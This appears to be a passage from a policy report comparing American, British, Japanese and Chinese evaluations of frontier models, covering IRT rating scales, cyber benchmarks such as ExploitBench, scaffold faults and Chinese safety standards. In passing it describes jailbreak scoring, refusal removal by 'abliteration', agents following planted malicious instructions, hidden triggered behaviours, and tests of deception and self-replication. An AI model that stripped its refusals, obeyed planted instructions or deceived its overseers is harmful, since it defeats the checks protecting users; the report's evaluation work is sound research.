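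The effects of the scaffold and the token budget are harder to assess. CAISI ran every agent test with the same scaffold, a plain loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. These choices can lower CAISI's scores relative to other evaluators', but they are a weaker explanation for the gap between DeepSeek V4 and the American models, which had the same scaffold and budget. The same budget still hurts some models more than others, because a model that reasons at length before acting runs out of tokens sooner. CAISI doesn't report how often each model ran out, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the six-month gap is due to the budget.

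CAISI checked its installation by reproducing the developer's published results, as it later did for GLM-5.2, but in this case it used only GPQA-Diamond. That multiple-choice test doesn't require tools or a long series of steps, so it would probably not reveal a fault in the agent loop. Such a fault later spoiled a Japanese test of another Chinese model.

### From nine scores to one

CAISI turns the nine scores into a single figure with an approach based on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from exam testing. It estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, with AI models here taking the place of students. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

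*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When ability equals difficulty, *p* is one half. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e raised to the power θ − δ. If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. In this one-parameter version, tasks differ only in difficulty, while fuller versions also let them differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. CAISI chose the simple version because it predicted results well.

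CAISI then scales the ratings so that 400 points mean a tenfold change in odds, much like Elo ratings in chess. GPT-5.5 is rated 1260 and DeepSeek V4 is rated 800. The 460-point difference corresponds to an odds ratio of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. Each rating has a 95% margin of ±28 points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a margin of about ±40 points, and the odds ratio could be from 11 to 18.

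That ratio is larger than the one calculated from benchmark scores because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 44%, an odds ratio of less than 5. If a benchmark had three tasks with difficulties of 200, 800 and 1400, DeepSeek V4 would solve them 97%, 50% and 3% of the time, an average of 50%. GPT-5.5 would solve them nearly 100%, 93% and 31% of the time, an average of 75%. So GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 has an even chance, but would usually score lower than that on a whole benchmark where DeepSeek V4 scores 50%.

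DeepSeek considers its model the equal of Opus 4.6, which has 999 points on CAISI's scale. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree by about 200 points, or a factor of three in the odds. The equivalent lag in months depends on how fast the American frontier is moving. If GPT-5 is worth about 800 points, the frontier gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. It then gained another 261 in the two months to GPT-5.5. A 200-point gap is a lag of six months at the first pace and about six weeks at the second. Two institutes that want to compare gaps should exchange the points, because a lag in months also depends on an estimate of the pace of American progress.

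CAISI's first two assessments of Chinese models had no overall scale, so readers had to decide how to weigh the benchmark results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reports the largest gaps in software and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. In the second assessment, from December 2025, CAISI called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That description covered both a 14-point lead on one cyber benchmark, CVE-Bench, and an identical score on another, Cybench.

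The same assessment used a larger set of questions in its test of political narratives, and CAISI warned that the scores were not directly comparable with those from its own September evaluation.

When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks and drew confidence bands around its trend lines. The model matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, and matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of about four months.

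### Linking two institutes' scales

An IRT scale has no natural zero. If CAISI added 500 points to the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task, the predicted probabilities would stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty (θ − δ). This doesn't affect comparisons within one institute, but a rating of 1000 in London can't be compared with a rating of 1000 in Shanghai until something links the two scales.

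Suppose a London institute and a Shanghai institute each rate models using their own private questions, and each sets its zero at the average difficulty of those questions. London rates model P at 900 and Q at 1100, while Shanghai rates R at 900 and S at 1200. If Shanghai's questions are easier, R and S are rated too high relative to P and Q, so S may not be the best of the four despite its top rating. No one could detect this from the institutes' data, even with a hundred times as many private questions.

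A single model that both institutes have tested is enough to link their scales. If GLM-5.2 scores 1000 in London and 1150 in Shanghai, Shanghai's scale runs 150 points higher. Subtracting 150 from S's Shanghai score of 1200 gives 1050, which is lower than Q's score.

The correction calculated from a linking model is also uncertain. If each rating of GLM-5.2 has a margin of ±28 points, the 150-point correction has a margin of about ±40, nearly as large as the 50-point gap between Q and S. With four linking models measured equally well, the margin falls to about ±20. Using several models also provides a check on the method. If GLM-5.2's ratings give a correction of 150 points and another model's give 20, the two institutes' questions probably measure different abilities, or one institute has run a model badly. DeepSeek V4 would be a risky link on its own if London's questions were mostly mathematics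 and Shanghai's mostly hacking, because its ability differs so much between the two.

Shared questions, like shared models, can be used to compare the two institutes' scales. If both question banks contain the same 50 questions, the estimated difficulties of those questions show how far apart the scales are, even if the institutes have tested entirely different models. But both institutes have to see the shared questions, which makes leaks more likely. Translation may also change a question's difficulty, as in the Malay prompt that asked a model to "copy" handwriting rather than forge it.

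Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Each institute can test an identical copy on its own servers without asking the developer or showing its questions to anyone. The copy will still be available in three years, when a company may have changed or withdrawn a closed model. The two institutes would only have to share their ratings, margins of error and settings, and say which statistical model they had used. According to NIST, the guide AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should adopt such a model explicitly. Using linking models from both countries, such as GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, would be sensible in case a developer has trained on one side's questions.

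CAISI and UK AISI have already come close to checking such a link. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 of the institute's own short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. CAISI had found the same on a largely different set of cyber tasks. Both institutes also ranked DeepSeek V4 below GLM-5.2.

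The match on short puzzles did not hold on longer tasks. In UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4 fell below Sonnet 4.5, which had not been at the frontier of cyber capability. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

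### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the effects of hosting

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. They published the results a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some cyber tests: the 41 tasks of ExploitBench and the simulated network attack.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests and much worse than the leading American models. In the network attack it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It never reached the top level of ExploitBench, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

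The two institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber rating from ExploitBench alone. IRT made this possible because other models had attempted the same tasks, so the difficulty of each task was known. The interval is wider than for the other models because the estimate uses only 41 tasks. It does not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers compared with other kinds of hacking.

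As in CAISI's own capability tests, the American models ran with system-level safeguards disabled. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but the results are a poor guide to what a criminal could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, whereas the public versions of the American models have filters that can block such work. Kimi K3 might therefore be more useful than a stronger American model to an attacker with an ordinary account. The British and American institutes published one joint set of scores, so the exercise does not show how much their results would have differed if they had worked separately.

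ExploitBench gives a better idea of that because it is public and several organisations have used it on the same models. For each flaw, a model earns one point per attack capability it demonstrates, up to 16. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes ExploitBench scores for that model and two earlier Chinese ones. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic.

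Japan's AI Safety Institute then tested GLM-5.3 and at first got a very different result. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any attack it wrote for those tasks earned no points, however good it was. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its exchanges.

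The institute changed three scaffold settings. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each new input, kept newly received reasoning in the context, and explicitly requested the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37, which reversed their ranking. Because it made these changes together, the institute could not say which mattered most.

The fault lowered GLM-5.3's score by more than 7 points and GLM-5.2's by about half a point. Using the same scaffold for every model therefore does not guarantee fairness. CAISI was less exposed to this fault in its own tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 because it followed the developers' recommended settings for preserving the models' reasoning. If an institute had used GLM-5.3 as its only linking model before finding the fault, every rating it translated would have been badly wrong.

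The table below gives the ExploitBench results as percentages of the maximum score. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is converted from the roughly 9.8 points that the Japanese institute cites.

| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Z.ai | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 24 | 24.4 | 21.0 (first run 17.5) |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61 | – | 54.4 | 52.1 (first run 3.8) |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32 | 32.2 | – |
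| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | – | – | 32.6 |

Apart from the faulty first runs, the figures are fairly close. The highest figure for GLM-5.3 is the result of CAISI taking the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one. The gap for Opus 4.8 may be because CAISI had disabled the model's safeguards.

The agreement is encouraging because it includes two governments' institutes, a joint British and American team and a Chinese company, but it is probably weaker than it looks. Z.ai could have copied its figures for Kimi K3 from published results, as developers sometimes do for competitors' models. The Japanese institute published its report after Z.ai and CAISI. If an institute looks for faults when its score is surprising and stops once the score matches the others, that alone will produce some agreement. It would be safer to decide on the checks before the test,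 such as requiring every run to call the scoring tool at least once.

Most governments could afford to repeat the test. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost about $679 and took 74 hours. Governments could also publish their scores without revealing any private questions.

Other organisations' estimates of how far Chinese models lag depend on the scales they use. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses the cyber index of the research group Epoch AI to put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. UK AISI had put the older GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. The difference does not necessarily mean that the newer model lost ground, because the frontier jumped in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and Epoch AI's index uses different tests.

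### Private questions, prices and national interest

Chinese developers cannot check some of the tests that lower their CAISI ratings the most. CAISI has good reason to keep one of these tests, PortBench, private, since developers could train on it if it were published. But this means DeepSeek cannot see which tasks its model failed or whether any of those tasks had errors. Such errors do occur, and UK AISI found some faulty tasks in the July 2025 joint exercise. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July report on GLM-5.2 included only a short one.

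The private questions are also more exposed to US developers than to Chinese ones, because CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but sends its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. Agreements may well prevent the companies from using those questions, but a Chinese reader has no way to know. CAISI could reduce this doubt by publishing old questions after replacing them, or by letting an institute from a third country run PortBench.

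The cost comparison is open to a different objection, which is that CAISI excluded American models that cost significantly more per token than DeepSeek V4. It also excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. UK AISI used similar rules, counting only tasks that both models solved reliably, but it compared DeepSeek V4 with Opus 4.5, a model of similar cyber ability. DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

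Both results can be right. CAISI's filter suits a buyer who wants to know whether any American model is about as good and as cheap. But it excludes the expensive American models before the comparison, which hides most of what their users would save by switching. A reader who saw only CAISI's figure would think that Chinese and American prices were much closer than they are. CAISI describes the filter openly, so readers can correct for it.

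CAISI also has a national interest in the result. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". NIST (2026) said in a March 2026 presentation that the office's focus areas include tracking strategic competition with China and shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. According to the office's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. This mandate puts the office in a poor position to act as a neutral evaluator for a Chinese ministry.

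Its published scores do not look rigged, though. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. Seven months later, it reported that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper. CAISI also found in the 2025 report that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In July 2026, it reported that none of the public attacks of this kind had succeeded against GLM-5.2. An office bending its results to suit the secretary would have had little reason to publish either of the later findings. National interest is more likely to affect which tests an office chooses, which results it puts first and what it leaves unpublished.

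Chinese commentators have directed that suspicion at American reports more generally. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, is a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a preface, the Chinese editors warn that the report reflects American speculation, not objective fact, and argue that such security threats are used to lobby for action against China. The preface shows the kind of reception a US government test could get in China, though it is not a reply to CAISI's measurements.

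*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent in October. This can be compatible with a lag of many months, because the size of the gap depends on the tests. In CAISI's own table, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 are level on one mathematics test, three points apart on the other two and 39 points apart on hacking puzzles. An average will therefore show a smaller gap if it gives more weight to nearly solved tests than to difficult ones.

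Some American politicians have the opposite worry, that the tests are too favourable to Chinese models. A House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report published on 20 November found that these models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This concern has some basis, because a hidden instruction that activates only in rare circumstances would not appear in a benchmark score, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes no test for one. But the same concern applies to models from any country, and no result can reassure the people who hold it unless someone says which test would settle it.

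The think tank also asks the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. CAISI has never worked that fast on the models covered here. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 after 22 days and published it after 31. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week and covered two cyber tests. The first Japanese run of GLM-5.3 is a good argument against a three-day limit. An institute that had to publish immediately might have reported that the summer's most capable open-weight hacking model had almost no hacking ability.

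By early December 2026, GLM-5.3 was still the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of the office's publications. The office is still publishing other work. Under its new name, it has issued a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help people get from AI with a task, and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

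## Chinese tests of Chinese and foreign models

China had a government-backed safety test for AI models well before CAISI assessed its first Chinese model. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. It runs the benchmark with an industry body, the AI Industry Alliance, which helps to bring in companies. In the 2026 round, companies register, CAICT tests their products in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises results, according to Ding (2026), in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The round is separate from the security assessment that Chinese law requires before a public launch. Companies that expect to do badly can therefore stay out, so the certificates will be weak evidence of how safe Chinese models are on average. CAISI avoids this problem with open-weight models because it can download any of them.

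The benchmark's scope has changed several times. The 2024 version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications, with topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update in May 2025 gave results only for hallucinations, as Ding noted in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Ding thought this suggested the benchmark was shrinking, but corrected the point after finding a detailed set of tests on coding models. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, along with tests of agents and of AI in industries such as energy and finance.

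The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of that list, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #26*. The first results of the year were for agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2.

### Fifteen coding models, mostly without names

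CAICT's most detailed published results come from July 2025, when it tested 15 open-source coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. *AI Safety in China #24* gives the figures behind the ratings. Non-experts who described the code they wanted in ordinary language got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite supplied code for malicious use.

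These figures are alarming, but a foreign institute can do little with them because CAICT leaves most of its published results anonymous. Readers know, for example, that two of the 15 models are high risk, but not which two. Security does not require this anonymity, because anyone can download an open-source model and attack it. If UK AISI had the models' names and the test questions, it could rerun the whole test on its own servers.

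CAICT also reported, with the same problem, that the harmful output of an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% under attack. This means the rate tripled, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

CAICT is more open about R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. In a joint test with the payments company Ant Group, it found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive categories", which it called a new type of content security risk. An American tester with a different list of sensitive subjects would get a different percentage. CAICT's report also says that researchers at Peking University found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make R1 keep reasoning, unable to stop. This is probably the easiest result in the report for a foreigner to check, because the report names the model and the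 test is a single phrase.

### Shanghai AI Lab's zones

Shanghai AI Lab, which also develops the Intern series of models, names the models it tests and assesses how close they are to a level of danger that would justify suspending them. Its framework, written with Concordia AI, sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk that the lab considers intolerable. Models below both lines are in the green zone and suitable for routine deployment. Models in the yellow zone need stronger protections and controlled deployment, while development or deployment should be suspended for models in the red zone. The lab assigns a model to a zone by considering where people would use it, who might cause harm and which capabilities would make that harm possible.

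In its first technical report, published in July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab applied this to seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

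That last result came out in the same month as CAICT's test, which rated two coding models high risk largely because they could help an attacker. The two organisations were probably measuring different things. CAICT tested whether a model would write attack code for a person, while the Shanghai lab is more interested in whether a model can carry out an attack itself. The lab's PACEbench test puts a model in a network of several machines without telling it which are vulnerable, and requires it to chain attacks together or get past real defences. Seven frontier models completed some of the simple tasks in 2025, but none got past a web application firewall. A model that fails PACEbench can still write malware that is useful to someone who knows how to use it.

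PACEbench concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That conclusion now looks outdated, because Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in July 2026. Liu and colleagues had already made the test harder by adding 17 scenarios in version 1.5 of the report, dated 15 February 2026. That version covers five areas but omits biological and chemical risks, even though the first report could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for those risks.

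Zones are difficult to compare across borders because they combine a measurement with a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. If evaluators in Shanghai put a model in the green zone and evaluators in London consider it dangerous, they may have measured identical scores but applied different thresholds. The thresholds can also change. The lab and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of their framework on 19 July 2026, according to the references in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). If that version moved a yellow line, a model could change zones even if its behaviour stayed the same. A foreign institute should therefore ask for the scores behind the zones.

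Even those scores do not produce an obvious overall ranking. *DeepSight* (2026), a paper on an open-source testing toolkit that draws on the lab's account of frontier risks, ranks models by an overall score, but eight different models take first place on at least one of its dimensions, and none does so on more than two. The weight given to each dimension therefore strongly affects which model ranks as safest, just as CAISI's equal weighting of five domains affects how far behind it places DeepSeek.

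### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the easiest of the three Chinese efforts for foreigners to use, because most of its tests are public benchmarks from Western researchers. These include WMDP for dangerous knowledge, Cybench for hacking, LAB-Bench for biology and StrongREJECT for jailbreaks. The platform also uses SciKnowEval, from Zhejiang University, for harmful biology questions.

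For each of its four areas (cyber, biological, chemical and loss of control), the platform gives a model a capability score and a safety score and combines them into a risk index. A simplified version shows why this index can't be compared with CAISI's ratings. Let *C* be capability and *S* safety, both from 0 to 1, and let the index be

*R* = *C*(1 − *S*).

A capable model with strong safeguards, say *C* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.9, has an index of 0.08. A model half as capable with weak safeguards, *C* = 0.4 and *S* = 0.5, has an index of 0.20. The first model would rank far ahead on CAISI's capability scale, while the second looks more dangerous on a risk index. Both measures are reasonable as long as readers don't confuse them.

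The first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the GPT and Claude families scored consistently low on the index in all four areas. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had risen and then fallen in cyber, biological and chemical risk. The highest recorded index rose over the year by 31% for cyber, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

The individual benchmark results are more useful to another institute than the index. The top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year on WMDP's cyber questions, and from 55.4 to 91.7 on a Meta test of exploiting software flaws. Four models beat human experts at finding mistakes in biological lab protocols. Safeguards had not kept up with these capabilities. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful biology questions in SOSBench, another public benchmark, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

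In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were now improving, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Loss of control also had the fastest-growing index in the first report, so the worst trend of 2025 seems to have continued.

On 12 August, three weeks after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen "severalfold". The original tests seem unlikely to have produced such a jump. A model with the top 2025 score on all three cyber benchmarks (88.0, 91.7 and 40.0 on Cybench) would have averaged about 73, and a perfect score of 100 would be only 37% higher. A collapse in safeguards could multiply an index several times, but Concordia had just reported that misuse safeguards were improving. New tests or a new formula in version 2.0 therefore probably explain part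 of the rise. Comparing the same 2025 models' scores under both versions would test this, and the same method could link the scales of two institutes.

### When both sides use the same benchmark

Shared benchmarks remove only one source of disagreement, the choice of questions. For example, researchers at two American organizations, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, designed the MASK benchmark to measure honesty separately from knowledge. A tester first asks the model a neutral question to find out what it believes. The tester then pressures it to say something else, for instance by having it speak for a company with something to hide. A grader checks whether the new answer contradicts the belief, so a false answer that matches the belief does not count as a lie.

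In Concordia's first report, only four models scored above 80 on MASK, and 30% of models scored below 50. Another institute would need to know how Concordia scored evasive answers before comparing those figures with its own. Suppose a model tells the truth on 45 questions out of 100, lies on 15 and evades the other 40. It would score 45 if only truthful answers count as honest, which would place it among Concordia's lowest-scoring models, but 85 if evasive answers also count, which would place it among the highest.

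Jailbreak test scores can mislead in a similar way. StrongREJECT includes 31 ways of getting round a model's refusals, and 40% of the models in Concordia's first report scored above 80 on it. For its own cyber safeguards test, CAISI tries 30 public jailbreaks and keeps the one that works best against each model. A model that fully resists 30 of 31 jailbreaks and always fails against the last would have an average score of about 97 but a score of zero against the best attack. The average is relevant to an attacker who picks a method at random. Most attackers can be expected to keep trying, so CAISI's approach is better for estimating the risk of misuse. However, a Chinese reader who compared its numbers with an average would think that the Americans had found far weaker safeguards.

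Cybench is probably the best existing link between the two countries' evaluations. Concordia uses it, UK AISI used it in the joint test of July 2025, and CAISI still includes older Cybench results in its overall scale. Concordia's top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0, which would be 10 and then 16 of the benchmark's 40 puzzles. The two unnamed models in the joint test averaged 11% and 8%. Different models could easily explain the gap between these averages and Concordia's scores.

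Even for a single model, results would still depend on the number of attempts allowed. If a model solves a puzzle one time in ten, a tester who allows ten attempts and counts any success will record the puzzle as solved 65% of the time. Results would also depend on access, since Concordia presumably tests closed American models with their public filters on, while CAISI runs its capability tests with them off.

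These problems are fairly easy to fix. If Concordia and CAISI exchanged the prompts, attempt limits, grader instructions and raw transcripts for one open-weight model on Cybench, they would know within days whether their scores agreed. Leaked questions are a harder problem. A model trained on StrongREJECT's requests might refuse those and little else. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark. The difference may come from the kind of task, as with DeepSeek V4, but it is a reason not to rely on public tests alone.

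### DeepSeek and GLM, side by side

DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models have been through both Chinese and American tests. The table below lists the closest matches. CAISI's 2025 figures come from NIST's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, and its 2026 findings come from the GLM-5.2 assessment.

| Subject | Chinese finding | CAISI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with a jailbreak | CAICT, 2025: 15 coding models from Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek refused fewer than 40% | 2025: DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% |
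| American models under jailbreaks | Concordia AI, 2025: only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 out of 100 | 2025: American models answered 8% |
| Sensitive biology questions | Concordia AI, 2025: 15% of all models refused more than 80% | 2026: GLM-5.2 answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones |
| Harmful tasks given to agents | CAICT, 2026: many on-device agents did not reliably refuse | 2026: GLM-5.2 refused none of ten |

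The findings agree in every row. The agreement on American models is the most persuasive, because a Chinese organisation and a US government office both found them harder to jailbreak, and the Chinese organisation had no patriotic reason to report that result.

The two results in the first row are compatible, but neither confirms the other. A model that answers 94% of requests can have refused at most 6%, but CAICT's figure covers 15 models, only two of which were DeepSeek's. If those two refused 6% of requests and the other 13 refused 40%, the average would be about 35%, which fits what CAICT reported. CAICT's figure would also fit if DeepSeek's models had refused more than the rest, and only CAICT can say which case is true.

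The biology row has a different weakness, which is that it compares two different measures. Concordia counts refusals, while CAISI counts fully compliant answers and measures how much relevant detail they contain, without checking its accuracy. The tests are also months apart and use different questions, so the size of any gap between their results has no clear meaning.

None of the four rows compares the same version of a model on the same questions. GLM-5.2 would be a good model to start with, because CAISI has published the model's scores with error margins and described how it ran the tests. CAICT or the Shanghai lab could run GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, probably for about what Japan's institute spent on GLM-5.3. The result would help show whether Chinese and American laboratories can measure the same thing.

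Safety scores for open-weight models can understate the risk, whoever produces them, because users who run such a model themselves can remove its refusals. One method is "abliteration", which alters the model's parameters to suppress refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Concordia's first report found open-weight and closed models about equally safe, but against a determined attacker the open-weight models are less safe than that finding suggests.

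### Independence on the Chinese side

CAISI's national mandate gives reason to doubt its judgments of Chinese models, but the Chinese testers also have interests. CAICT belongs to the ministry responsible for the growth of China's technology industry, and it relies on companies to volunteer for its tests. It does publish unflattering results, but an anonymous bad result harms no company. Such a result is therefore weaker evidence of independence than CAISI's finding, published under its own name, that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper than the American alternative.

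Politics also affects what CAICT looks for. CAICT itself observed in a November 2025 report that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. In the same report, it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, reasoning that it would be very severe but is unlikely soon, and did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. As with CAISI, the choice of tests may bias the results more than the scoring does.

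The three Chinese efforts are also connected. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote their framework together, so their agreement about which risks matter is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. Zhou Bowen, the lab's director and a co-author of its February risk report, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260, China's main standards body for the field, set up in March 2026. Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. The people who test models are therefore helping to write the standards for testing them. The United States has a similar arrangement, with CAISI housed inside NIST.

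Concordia describes itself as an independent social enterprise. In November 2026 it published a risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, a company whose models any monitor of Chinese AI would need to cover. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai. Readers of Concordia's scores for Z.ai should know about this relationship, although working with a developer is not improper. CAISI also depends on developers for the unfiltered versions of their models. Concordia's high marks for American companies in 2025 are some reassurance that it does not simply favour its Chinese partners.

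At the working group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Concordia's benchmark scores would be the easiest of the Chinese results so far for a foreign institute to check before accepting, since the questions are mostly public and many of the models are downloadable. Shanghai AI Lab's scores, excluding its zones, could come next. A CAICT certificate would be much harder to accept unless CAICT also provided the model's name, the questions and the transcripts.

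## One answer judged under Chinese, European and American rules

Even if CAICT supplied the model's name, the questions and the transcripts, a foreign institute could still reject its result because the two sides disagree about which answers are good. If a user asks whether Taiwan is part of China and the model replies that it always has been, the Chinese standard for chatbots treats that answer as acceptable, and a refusal or a denial could count against the model. A US government test of Chinese models counts agreement with Beijing's talking points as a fault. The European rules for advanced models don't score individual political answers.

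### China's 31 risks

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document, set out China's test as part of the safety assessment that companies need before launching a public chatbot. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, a national standard with the same title (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The new standard keeps the earlier list of risks, question bank sizes and pass marks. The "T" means it is a recommended standard, but it is partly meant to support the official filing process, so a company that ignores it may struggle to launch.

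The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which explains much of its list.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, regional origin, occupation | 50 |
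| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in medicine or finance | 20 |

Each company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The minimums in the table account for 1,130 of them, and the company decides how to distribute the rest. People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software checks another sample of at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of answers must be free of all 31 risks.

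In a separate test of refusals, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

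A model therefore can't pass by refusing to discuss Chinese politics. It has to answer without creating any of the 31 risks, which include undermining national unity. If a company includes a question about Taiwan among those the model should answer, Beijing's position is probably the only safe reply.

Political expectations also affect some Chinese tests of general knowledge. China Media Project (2025) says two common ones, C-Eval and CMMLU, reflect what Chinese developers think a model must know to discuss the country's political system correctly. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and others report scores in the 80s or 90s on these tests. A foreign reader could mistake such a score for a pure measure of capability.

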